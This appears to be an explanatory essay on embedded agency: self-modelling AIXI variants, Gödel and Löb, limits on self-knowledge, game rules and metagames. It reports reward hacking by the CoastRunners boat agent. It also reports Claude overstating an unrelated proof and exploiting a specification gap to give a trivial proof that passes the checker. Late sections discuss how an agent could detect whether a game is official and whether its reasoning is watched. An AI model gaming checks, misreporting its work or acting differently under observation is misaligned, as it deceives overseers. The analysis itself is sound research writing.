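A simpler way to include AIXI in its own model of the world is to keep the ordinary programs but have them predict AIXI's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

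Joint AIXI considers programs that take no input and print a whole history of actions and percepts as a single sequence. To evaluate an action, it assumes that the action comes next in the sequence and calculates which percepts would then be likely. AIXI gives more weight to programs that have predicted its percepts well. Joint AIXI also counts how well they have predicted its actions, so its own choices become evidence about what kind of world it is in.

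This can lead it astray. Suppose a button really does pay a reward for every press, and joint AIXI considers only two hypotheses:

- On hypothesis A, it presses or doesn't press at random, with equal chances, and every press pays.
- On hypothesis B, it presses at every step, and the button pays ten times and then never again.

Joint AIXI starts out thinking A is 100 times as likely as B, then presses the button ten times and gets ten rewards. Ordinary AIXI would not change its view of the button, since both hypotheses predicted those rewards. But B also predicted the presses, while A gave each of them a probability of only one half. When joint AIXI considers an eleventh press, which would also fit B, it favours B by 2¹¹/100, or about 20 to 1. It therefore expects the button to stop giving rewards, and its only reason is its own regular pressing.

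If joint AIXI considered every program, this mistake would not last, because a simpler program predicts that joint AIXI always presses the button and that the button always gives a reward. Wyeth and Hutter asked whether similar mistakes could last forever. Joint AIXI is uncomputable, so the true source of its actions is not among its hypotheses, and it is hard to prove anything useful about how well it predicts those actions. They therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

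In their test environment, the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back as its reward. Adapting an earlier theorem about sequences, they proved that for some endless series of actions, which no program could generate, joint AIXI never becomes reliably sure that the next reward will match the action. The total probability it assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero. The total probability AIXI assigns to them never falls below a fixed positive level, because "the reward copies the action" is one of AIXI's hypotheses and nothing the agent does can reduce its weight.

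Wyeth and Hutter also proved that a corrected version of joint AIXI eventually predicts the percepts correctly in any computable environment without chance, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. The correction is needed because some programs print part of a history and then stop, or run on without printing anything more, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The corrected version divides each probability by their total. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that the result doesn't extend to environments with chance, but the question is open.

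The negative theorem shows that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee that AIXI has, even in a trivial environment. It does not show that joint AIXI would fail in practice, if anyone could run it, because joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never choose the ones that mislead it. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs. They also describe a compromise whose programs predict both actions and percepts but gain or lose weight only according to how well they predict the percepts. The compromise gives any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI would give it, and at least a fixed fraction of the probability that joint AIXI would give it.

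### Agents that are part of their own hypotheses

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with an oracle. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a complete account of how the agent and its environment behave together. The agent updates its beliefs about universes after each action and each percept, as in joint AIXI. Its hypotheses, unlike joint AIXI's, include the true universe, with the agent in it, so its predictions about itself and its environment converge on the truth.

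The table compares these "embedded AIXI" agents with the others. Self-AIXI, an earlier design, uses separate models of its environment and its own policy.

| Agent | What it predicts | Can its hypotheses include agents like itself? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | No |
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts | Yes, as parts of the environment |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and, separately, its own actions | Yes, with suitable lists of policies and environments |
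| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | No |
| Embedded AIXI | Actions and percepts together | Yes, including itself |

Some embedded AIXI agents use a reflective oracle. Others use a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own overall predictions rather than about individual machines. The new oracle deals more cleanly with programs that never finish, because it leaves out their missing probability, while a reflective oracle may assign that probability to either answer. But all the agents that use the new oracle must start with the same beliefs, and they can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can't plan exactly over an unlimited future.

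Modelling oneself and the environment together helps when they have something in common. Suppose an agent knows that it has one of two equally likely designs, and that another player has the same design. A joint model has to distinguish only two possibilities, so its total prediction loss is at most one bit. Two separate models, one for each player, allow four combinations, which raises the limit to two bits. These are only upper limits, but averaged over the agent's starting beliefs, the joint model can't do worse than the separate ones.

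The difference in behaviour is clearest in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so under classical game theory both copies defect and get 1 each. An embedded agent that knows its opponent is a copy expects its opponent to make the same choice, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

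The agents don't need to know in advance that they are copies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* works through a repeated version of the game in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool as its own. Cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting if the other is a copy and 1 less if it is independent, so an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

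If both have defected for *k* rounds, let *m* be the probability that a policy from the pool would do this against an opponent who also defects. A pair of copies had to draw one such policy, and an independent pair had to draw two, so the odds in favour of a copy are α to (1 − α)*m*. The agent therefore cooperates when

α > m/(1 + m)

At the start *m* is 1, and α would have to exceed one half for the agents to cooperate. Over the rounds *m* falls, because fewer policies in the pool would have defected every time. If α is 0.1, and *m* is 0.17 after three rounds and 0.10 after four, the threshold drops from about 0.15 to about 0.09, which is below α. Both agents therefore defect in the first four rounds and cooperate from then on. If 12% of the pool would always defect, the threshold never falls below about 0.11 and the agents never cooperate.

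Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about whether this cooperation is rational. Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects, and one twin's choice has no effect on the other's. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them, and cooperating is evidence that one's twin cooperates too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential view, partly because it allows new ways to cooperate and partly because current AI models learn to predict which things occur together rather than the effects of interventions. The first reason won't persuade anyone who thinks cooperating here is a mistake.

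A better argument is that a universe with two copies of a program takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different programs of the same size, so an agent that favours simple universes should take the possibility of copies seriously. The paper proves that AIXI-style starting beliefs always link the agent to its environment to some degree, whichever programming language we use to measure simplicity. The proof doesn't fix the value of α for any particular pair of agents, and the example shows how much can depend on that value.

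A Cartesian agent can learn to cooperate in the same game if it starts with a strong enough belief that the environment copies its moves. This belief would be wrong, since its opponent is a separate agent that makes its own decisions. But the two moves match in every round, so the agent would never see evidence of its mistake. The two agents would behave identically but have different beliefs about what kind of system they were in.

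Accurate self-prediction does not guarantee good decisions either. An agent may wrongly believe that any departure from its routine would bring disaster. It then never departs from the routine, so it never tests that belief, and all its predictions about what actually happens come true. The paper proves that in a general environment, any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium if the agents hold suitable beliefs of this kind. It also proves that an embedded AIXI that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can stay stuck with a poor policy forever under at least some measures of simplicity. Self-AIXI can get stuck in the same way, contrary to its designers' conjecture.

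### Finding oneself in a model

Checking whether a particular model contains the agent is different from having the right hypothesis on the list. We can make this question precise by treating the agent and the model as Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. At each step, a machine's rules determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol it is reading. If the agent is in the model, some part of the model should go through the same steps as the agent.

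A strict test requires every step the agent can take to have an identical step in the model, between corresponding states. For an agent that copies the first symbol on its tape into the next square, moves back and stops, a model passes if its rules contain this exact routine, which a computer can check quickly. The model may use the routine once or many times, but each time the routine runs to the end before anything else in the world changes. Real agents can't pause the world to think, and may be destroyed before they finish.

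A looser test allows other things to happen between the agent's steps. Two consecutive states of the agent need only correspond to states in the model that are connected by some path. The weather in the model can change along the way, and other paths can lead to futures in which the agent never finishes. This is closer to what an embedded agent needs, and checking it should not be much harder, although the exact amount of computation required is unclear.

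Both tests look for one particular way of writing the agent. Two chess programs in different programming languages might choose the same move in every position, and a search for the code of one would miss the other. A better test would look for anything that behaves the same way as the agent, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way.

A positive result would also leave a lot unsettled. If the model contains two matches for the agent, the test can't identify which one is the agent running the test. The model could also be wrong about everything outside the agent. An agent could know its own code perfectly and still take the real internet for a simulation, a mistake that AI models have made.

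### Does reflective AIXI count as embedded?

MIRI calls embedded agents "non-Bayesian" because they are too small to consider whole worlds. Reflective AIXI seems to be a counterexample, since it is Bayesian and can exist in the worlds it considers, alongside other agents like itself. One could argue that it is already embedded, and that real agents differ from it only in having limited resources.

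The objection is right about part of what "embedded" means. Reflective AIXI is made of the same stuff as its environment, since both are machines that use the oracle. But an embedded agent is also supposed to be smaller than its world, and reflective AIXI can work out everything that follows from every hypothesis about its world. The theory explains why reflective AIXI is a good design for an agent with that ability, but it can't show whether a warehouse robot with a small computer and a few seconds to decide is well designed.

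The robot has to reason about shelves and boxes because it can't track atoms. It may need several models at different levels of detail, and these can contradict one another. It also has to decide when a rough model is no longer good enough. MIRI notes that standard probability theory gives little guidance on this.

The nearest practical counterpart to an embedded AIXI may be a neural network trained on records of agents interacting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that such a network can predict both its own next action and the other agent's reply without an endless regress, because it doesn't simulate anybody. It can also reason for a few steps about what the other agent expects it to do. This adds computation but no evidence, and it helps only because the network's first prediction was imperfect. Nobody can guarantee that such a network can represent the true situation.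 If it can't, it may become very confident in the best of several wrong answers, as the agent with the coin did.

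## What does logic stop a reasoner from knowing about its own system?

Logic prevents any reasoner that works by fixed rules of proof from learning some facts about those rules, however long it works. More memory and faster hardware would make it easier for an agent to model its world, but they would not remove this limit. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* approaches the subject through a puzzle small enough to try by hand.

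### The MU puzzle

The puzzle uses strings of the letters M, I and U. The player starts with MI and may apply four rules in any order:

1. If a string ends in I, add a U to the end.
2. Double everything after the M.
3. Replace any III with U.
4. Delete any UU.

The goal is to produce MU. Rule 2 turns MI into MII and then MIIII, rule 3 can turn that into MUI, and rule 1 gives MUIU. A player can carry on like this for hours and never reach MU.

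The player can't produce MU because it has zero I's, which is a multiple of three, and no string the player produces can have a multiple of three I's. The starting string has one I. Rules 1 and 4 leave the number alone, rule 2 doubles it, and rule 3 reduces it by three. If a number isn't a multiple of three, doubling it or subtracting three won't make it one.

This proof is about the rules and doesn't use them to derive strings. Hofstadter calls this "jumping out of the system." A program that only applied the four rules would print new strings forever, and none of them would show that MU can't be derived.

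A person who solves the puzzle moves from its system into arithmetic, which has rules too, although the phrase may suggest leaving rules behind altogether. A program that could do arithmetic could easily check the proof.

Hofstadter also translates the puzzle into numbers, writing 3 for M, 1 for I and 0 for U. MI becomes 31, and rule 1 lets us multiply any number ending in 1 by ten. The question about MU becomes whether operations of this kind can turn 31 into 30. The MIU system is too simple to express anything about itself, but arithmetic can express statements about its own formulas and proofs if we encode them as numbers in much the same way, as Kurt Gödel did in 1931.

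### What Gödel and Löb proved

Let *T* be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for which a program can check any proof. "*T* ⊢ *P*" means that *T* proves the sentence *P*. "□*P*" encodes this claim about *T* as a sentence of arithmetic, so that it can appear in *T*'s own proofs.

Gödel constructed a sentence *G* for which *T* ⊢ *G* ↔ ¬□*G*, so *G* is true exactly when *T* doesn't prove it. If *T* proved *G*, it would also prove □*G*, which contradicts *G*. A consistent *T* therefore doesn't prove *G*, so *G* is true. This is the core of his first incompleteness theorem.

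The second theorem concerns consistency. Let Con(*T*) be the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), which says that *T* never proves that 0 equals 1. Then:

If *T* is consistent, *T* ⊬ Con(*T*).

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

If *T* ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then *T* ⊢ *P*.

In words, a system can prove "if I can prove *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P* anyway.

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, prove the second theorem for any consistent system with axioms a program can recognise and a modest amount of arithmetic. The arithmetic has to include mathematical induction for statements of the form "some number passes this check". The argument also needs □ to behave as follows:

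- D1: if *T* ⊢ *P*, then *T* ⊢ □*P*.
- D2: *T* ⊢ □(*P* → *Q*) → (□*P* → □*Q*).
- D3: *T* ⊢ □*P* → □□*P*.

Löb's theorem follows from this in a few steps. Suppose *T* ⊢ □*P* → *P*. Gödel's method also yields a sentence *S* for which *T* ⊢ *S* ↔ (□*S* → *P*).

1. By D1 and D2, *T* ⊢ □*S* → (□□*S* → □*P*).
2. D3 supplies □□*S* whenever □*S* holds, so *T* ⊢ □*S* → □*P*.
3. Since *T* ⊢ □*P* → *P*, it follows that *T* ⊢ □*S* → *P*.
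4. That is equivalent to *S*, so *T* ⊢ *S*, and D1 gives *T* ⊢ □*S*.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give *T* ⊢ *P*.

Gödel's second theorem is the case where *P* is "0 = 1". Con(*T*) is then equivalent to □*P* → *P*, so if *T* proved Con(*T*), it would also prove that 0 = 1.

Whether *T* can prove its own consistency depends on how "provable" is defined. In J. Barkley Rosser's variant, a proof of *P* counts only if there is no shorter proof of not-*P*. Saitou and Noguchi show that *T* can prove its own consistency in this sense. But the result means little, because *T* has a short proof that 0 ≠ 1 and only needs to check that none of the few shorter proofs proves 0 = 1.

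*T* can also prove quite a lot about itself in the ordinary sense. For any particular length, a consistent *T* can check every proof up to that length and confirm that none of them ends in 0 = 1. It can't prove this for all lengths at once. It can even prove that it is subject to Gödel's theorem:

*T* ⊢ Con(*T*) → ¬□Con(*T*)

A stronger system can prove Con(*T*). The usual axioms of set theory, for example, prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. One could also add Con(*T*) to *T* as a new axiom, but the enlarged system can't prove its own consistency either. Neither approach would reassure someone who seriously doubted *T*, since a stronger system assumes more. A proof from *T* itself would be no more reassuring, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

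### Trusting one's own future proofs

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to rely on reasoning it hasn't done yet. Suppose our chess program is about to install a new version of itself that uses the same axioms and takes an action only after proving it harmless. Before installing it, the current program tries to prove that whatever the new version does will be harmless.

To do that, the program must infer "this action is harmless" from "the new version has proved that this action is harmless". Since both versions use the same axioms, this step has the form □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove it only for actions that it can already prove harmless. It would have to check the new version's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of a successor that can deal with unforeseen situations.

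The program can't fix this by adding an axiom that everything it proves is true. If the axiom also covered proofs that use it, Löb's theorem would let the program prove any sentence. The program could instead choose a successor with weaker axioms, which it may be able to prove sound. But that successor would need a weaker successor of its own, so each generation would have weaker axioms than the one before.

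Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It matters for designs such as the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the new code is better. If the new code will also act on proofs, the machine may first have to show that those proofs are reliable.

People manage without such guarantees. A mathematician who finds one of their proofs in an old notebook usually trusts it, because most of their past proofs have held up. An agent could similarly give its future proofs a 99.9% chance of being right, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule that out. The obstacle is serious for an agent that insists on certainty before it changes itself, but it's much less clear how serious it is for anyone else.

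### Lucas and Penrose

In 1959 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows that people are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument and, with Stuart Hameroff, proposed that quantum processes in the brain explain how people differ from machines. The argument runs roughly as follows. Any machine that does arithmetic works according to some formal system *T*. If *T* is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel sentence *G*. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that *G* is true, and so can do something the machine can't. The same reasoning applies to every such machine, so the person isn't a machine.

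Most scholars reject the argument, and its weak point is the claim that the person can see that *G* is true. Gödel's proof shows only that if *T* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *T* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, the person has to know that *T* is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for a short list of familiar axioms, but a system that matched everything a human mathematician could ever prove might be so complicated that nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent.

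A person could therefore be a machine without knowing which one. They could even have a printout of the right program and fail to recognise it as their own. Gödel concluded, more cautiously than Lucas, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve.

People also sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, so the theorem, which covers only consistent systems, may not apply to them. Lucas could reply that people correct contradictions when they notice them, but a machine can do that too.

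The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. The rest of us can say so because the sentence isn't about us, not because we are a different kind of being from Lucas. In the same way, a person has an advantage over *T* because they are looking at it from outside, and another machine could have the same advantage.

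### Programs that prove Gödel's theorems

Other machines do have it. Natarajan Shankar produced a computer-checked proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986, and several others followed. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes Lawrence Paulson's nearly 12,400-line proof of both theorems for a theory of finite sets. Saitou and Noguchi proved both theorems for arithmetic itself, using Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. As a corollary, they showed that for any suitable *T*, there is a true sentence that *T* can't prove, which bears directly on Lucas's argument. Lean can verify this because it uses a stronger system than the arithmetic the proof is about.

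Proving something about a system is different from proving it inside that system. Russell O'Connor's *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* proves the first incompleteness theorem in Coq, another proof checker. If he had proved it within arithmetic, the second theorem would have followed almost mechanically, because proofs in arithmetic could then have used arithmetic's own version of the first. His proof is outside arithmetic, so the second theorem doesn't follow from it in this way.

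Saitou and Noguchi faced a related problem, since they had to handle one formal system inside another that was itself inside Lean. They avoided much of the work by reasoning about structures that satisfy the axioms of arithmetic instead of writing out proofs at the innermost level.

People wrote those proofs and a computer checked them. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) presents a complete, AI-written proof of the second theorem for a simple system of arithmetic. Anthropic's Claude produced about 50,000 lines for the proof checker Agda, and Coquand wrote none of the code.

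Claude had two false starts. It first worked alone for several days from a published paper that, unknown to Coquand, contained a false theorem. Claude failed to prove that theorem, then announced another route to Gödel's result, but what it had proved had very little to do with Gödel. Coquand then switched to a set of 1963 lecture notes, which describe a function that lists everything the system proves but never specify that it lists nothing else. Claude took advantage of this gap to give a correct but trivial proof of a formula that looked like Gödel's second theorem.

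Agda would accept both results, because a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formula but does not check whether the formula means what its author intended. Coquand noticed the problem by asking what the formula was supposed to mean. He also supplied some of the ideas for the final proof, including a technique for reasoning within the inner system. So the experiment is good evidence that a program can reason about a formal system from a larger one, but weaker evidence that it will notice by itself when its formal description no longer matches what it is meant to describe.

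### Measuring and predicting from inside

Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about proofs. Some physicists have looked for similar limits on measurement and prediction, which would apply to an agent whether or not it reasoned by proof.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showed that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance plays a part. It assumes that the system includes something besides the observer, and that the observer's own state has to hold the result of the measurement.

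Suppose a tiny computer has three bits of memory, and a program inside it can use one of them to record what it finds. The computer has eight possible states, but the record has only two, so some states must leave the same record. Someone outside the computer with enough memory could tell all eight apart. The program can still learn something, such as whether one particular bit is on.

The physicist David Wolpert developed a more general argument about prediction. In Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, an "inference device" is anything inside the universe that someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question. Formally, it consists of two functions of the universe's whole history *u*. *X*(*u*) describes how the device is set up, and *Y*(*u*) is its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that

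whenever *X*(*u*) = *x*, *Y*(*u*) = 1 if and only if Γ(*u*) = γ

The definition covers observation, prediction and memory alike, because it doesn't mention when anything happens.

For every device, there is a yes-or-no quantity that it can't infer. The simplest is Γ = −*Y*, the opposite of the device's own answer. For example, a lamp could be wired to our chess program so that it comes on if the program answers "no" and stays off if the program answers "yes". If somebody then asks the program whether the lamp will be on, either answer will be wrong.

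More computing power or time doesn't help. The conclusion applies even to questions about the past. In a deterministic universe, yesterday's state fixes today's answer, so the program can't correctly answer "Was the universe yesterday in a state that leads you to answer 'no'?" Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, shows that the limits hold even in a finite, classical universe without chaos, and even for devices that can't refer to themselves.

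Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the whole future. The result is limited because the definition of inference requires the device to be guaranteed right in every possible history with the relevant setup, and because the question that defeats the device is one whose correct answer depends on the device's reply. Wolpert also proved that for any quantity, some other device could infer it, and he points out that we often care only about particular questions.

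The program with the lamp may also understand its situation perfectly. It could explain the wiring and correctly say that the lamp will do the opposite of whatever it answers, but it still can't give a correct "yes" or "no".

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) go much further and conclude that a system's knowledge of itself is "fundamentally confabulatory" and that, in general, the system can't test its model of itself. They argue that if a finite system exchanges a limited number of bits with its surroundings, no part of it can work out everything the system can observe, because a measuring component has more internal parts than the number of bits it reads. Adding a second component to monitor the first doesn't help, because the monitor has the same limitation.

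The first half of the argument supports the claim that self-models are incomplete, but calling them confabulated goes too far. A program can predict that it will take four seconds to choose a move, then check the prediction against a clock. This test leaves most of the program's workings unexamined, but it could have shown that the prediction was wrong.

### Knowing part of a boundary

Most of these results rule out complete knowledge, such as a guarantee covering proofs of every length, a measurement that separates every state, or a device that answers every question. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, quotes Gödel's explanation that a language can't give a complete account of itself because it can't define truth for its own sentences. But arithmetic can define truth for all of its sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, though no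 single definition covers them all.

An agent usually needs much less than complete knowledge to find a boundary. The chess program may need to determine whether it can write to the board file, whether another process reads its logs, or whether the software enforces a particular rule. It can do so without proving its own consistency or recording the computer's entire state. The player inside the MIU system likewise needed only one fact about the rules.

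Wolpert's result can apply to a question about the system's boundary if somebody makes the answer depend on what the agent concludes. Suppose the organisers decide to count a game as official if the program declares it a rehearsal, and as a rehearsal if the program declares it official. Either declaration will then be wrong. If the organisers respond only to what the program announces, it could work out their rule and make a correct prediction that it keeps to itself. If they can also read its reasoning, even a private conclusion could change the result.

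Such arrangements are unusual. When the organisers have already decided whether the game counts, logic doesn't stop the program from finding out, but the program may never receive any evidence of their decision.

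## How can layers of rules be described?

Before an agent can look for evidence of a hidden layer of rules, it needs some way to describe the layers it might find. The philosopher Bernard Suits provided a good starting point in his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His fuller definition has four parts, which a running race illustrates:

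- The goal is a state of affairs that we can describe without mentioning the rules, such as being across the finishing line before anyone else.
- The permitted means are the ways of reaching the goal that the rules allow, such as running round the track.
- The constitutive rules forbid more efficient means, such as cutting across the grass in the middle.
- The players accept these rules just because the rules make the activity possible.

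Suppose a runner cuts across the grass while no official is looking, crosses the line first and gets a medal. On Suits's account she hasn't won the race, because she stopped playing when she left the track.

Her shortcut shows the difference between four things that usually go together. The rules as written forbid it, but the rules as enforced don't, because they cover only what the officials notice and act on. The score, here the recorded order of finishing, puts her first. But if the event was meant to find the fastest runner in the school, it failed.

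The four can differ in other ways. An official might disqualify a runner for something the rulebook doesn't mention. Even if everyone obeys the rules, the fastest runner might lose because the leaders jog until the last lap, each waiting for someone else to speed up.

Suits's idea of accepting the rules also implies that we learn little about an agent from obedience it can't avoid. If the software rejects every illegal move, a chess program will play legally whether or not it accepts the rules. We learn more from its behaviour when it could break a rule and get away with it.

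### The boat that didn't finish the race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. It awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course, though most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes what happened when the company trained an agent to maximise its score.

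The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

The game's program allowed everything the boat did, and the points were genuine. The boat failed only to serve the game's two purposes. The game was meant to be a race, and OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark to measure how well learning systems handled racing games. Because the boat ignored the race, its high score did not measure that ability.

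Suits used the word "trifler" for someone who follows a game's rules but doesn't pursue its goal, like a chess player who makes only legal moves but has no interest in checkmate. The boat looks like a trifler to anyone watching, but the agent steering it had only learned which movements earned points. Nobody had given it the goal of finishing, so it was not neglecting a goal it knew about. Unlike some current AI models, it did not reason about its judges.

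One could object that OpenAI should have expected this from the score it chose. DeepMind (2020) uses the same boat to illustrate a known problem with rewarding an agent for steps along the way, which is that the extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. There is also a known way to avoid the problem. The designers give every position *s* a value Φ(*s*), such as the fraction of the course completed, and for each move they pay the agent

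Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

If the boat goes from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a*, it earns

[Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)] + [Φ(*c*) − Φ(*b*)] + [Φ(*a*) − Φ(*c*)] = 0

so going in circles is worthless. (The formula needs a small adjustment if the agent values later rewards less than earlier ones.) CoastRunners paid for the same targets again and again, so each circle made a profit. On this view, the agent correctly solved the problem it had, and the fault lay with the people who set it.

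The objection is right about the fault, but the example matters because the designers were surprised. They specialised in this kind of learning and had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. From the theory, they could have inferred that some high-scoring loop might exist, but to predict this one they would also have needed to notice the lagoon, the three targets and how quickly the targets came back. This single case shows that experts can mistake a score for a purpose even in a simple game, though not how often people do so.

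OpenAI suggested that an agent might avoid the mistake by training on many similar games, from which it could infer that the goal of a racing game is usually to finish. The agent would then estimate the purpose from experience instead of taking it from the score. It could still get the purpose wrong. If the racing games it was used to gave only a small penalty for leaving the road, it might conclude that leaving the road is minor even where it is dangerous.

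### Howard's metagames

Layers can also differ in what each player's choice can depend on. Nigel Howard's metagames describe layers of this kind, starting from the same prisoner's dilemma that an embedded agent played against its twin. Here the players, Ann and Ben, are not copies of each other. The only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

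*The Possibility of Cooperation* (Taylor, 1987) sets out Howard's construction step by step. The first step lets Ben's choice depend on Ann's, which gives him four possible policies: always cooperate, always defect, copy Ann's move, or do the opposite. In each cell of the table, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben always cooperates | Ben always defects | Ben copies | Ben does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
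| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | **1, 1** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Mutual defection, in bold, is still the only equilibrium. If Ben copied, Ann would want to cooperate, but if she cooperated, Ben would do better to defect.

The same table describes a game in which Ann moves first and Ben sees her move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces this game to David Hume, who imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. The second farmer will help today only if he expects help tomorrow. He has no reason to expect it, because by then the first farmer will have nothing to gain by helping, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

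In the next step, Ann's choice can depend on Ben's policy. She needs a reply to each of his four policies, and each reply can be C (cooperate) or D (defect), so she has 2⁴ = 16 options. We can write each option as four letters, in the order of the table's columns. For example, DDCD means Ann cooperates if Ben copies and defects otherwise. Three of the sixteen options lead to an equilibrium.

| Ann's option | Ben always cooperates | Ben always defects | Ben copies | Ben does the opposite |
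|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DDDD** | 3, 0 | **1, 1** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **DDCD** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | **2, 2** | 3, 0 |
| **CDCD** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | **2, 2** | 3, 0 |

There are no other equilibria. If Ben always cooperated or always did the opposite of what Ann did, her best reply would be to defect, leaving him with nothing. He can guarantee himself at least 1 by always defecting, so neither policy can be part of an equilibrium.

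If Ben always defects and Ann defects in return, he gets 1. He would switch if she were prepared to cooperate with any of his other policies, so this outcome is an equilibrium only if she defects against all four of his policies (DDDD).

If Ben copies and Ann replies by cooperating, he gets 2. He would switch to always defecting or doing the opposite only if she would cooperate then too, because he would get 3. To keep him copying, her second and fourth letters must be D. Her first can be C or D, which gives CDCD and DDCD.

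Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, although both players are as selfish as before. DDCD contains Ann's best reply to each of Ben's policies, so she has good reason to choose it. Ben's four policies earn him 0, 1, 2 and 0 against DDCD, so he chooses to copy Ann's move, and both players cooperate.

Reversing the players' roles leads to the same outcome. Adding a third step would give Ben 2¹⁶ = 65,536 options, but Howard proved that no further step produces an equilibrium with a new outcome.

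### Can the players foresee each other's choices?

Taylor objects that the players in a real one-off prisoner's dilemma choose independently. Ann and Ben must each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has done, however cleverly they reason. A referee could collect their conditional choices and work out the result, but that would be a different game, because one player would in effect be choosing after the other.

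Even a referee could not always produce a result. If Ann and Ben each submitted "I cooperate if and only if the other does", both could cooperate or both could defect, and their instructions would not determine which. Howard avoids this by putting one player a step above the other. But the players have the same role in the original game, so there is no reason in the game to put either of them higher.

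According to Taylor, Howard's 1971 book explains the dependence between choices in more than one way. Sometimes the players bargain, or one chooses in full knowledge of what the other has chosen. Elsewhere each player correctly predicts the other and acts as if their choices came in sequence. Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, called his solution descriptive, not normative. On that reading, he was describing which outcomes can be stable among people who anticipate one another, not telling Ann that she ought to cooperate with a stranger whose choice she can't foresee.

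This reply partly answers the objection, since people often predict each other fairly well. But it makes the theory depend on whether the prediction is good enough, which the tables don't show. Robinson (1975) raised a further difficulty in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*. If Ben persuades Ann that he will copy her, by metagame reasoning or in any other way, he can do better still by defecting at the last moment. Ann has the same temptation, so the original dilemma returns one level up.

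The difficulty is smaller for computer programs, because a program's instructions can settle in advance what it will do. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a different Howard (J. V. Howard, 1988), imagines a tournament in which each program can read its opponent's code before a one-off game. One program, MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play each other once, each MIRROR gets 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13 points and each defector gets 9.

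Even an extra space in its opponent's code makes MIRROR defect. Another of his programs comes closer to the policy of copying. It runs on a fast computer, computes what a slower program will do against it, and makes the same move. The slower program therefore does best to cooperate, since it gets 2 for cooperating and only 1 for defecting.

In this tournament, a program's place in the metagame depends on which programs can read its code and have time to run it. An embedded agent could be in the slower program's position without realising it. It also couldn't tell from a record of past moves alone, because two programs that always cooperate leave the same record as one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's moves.

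### Nomic, a game about changing the rules

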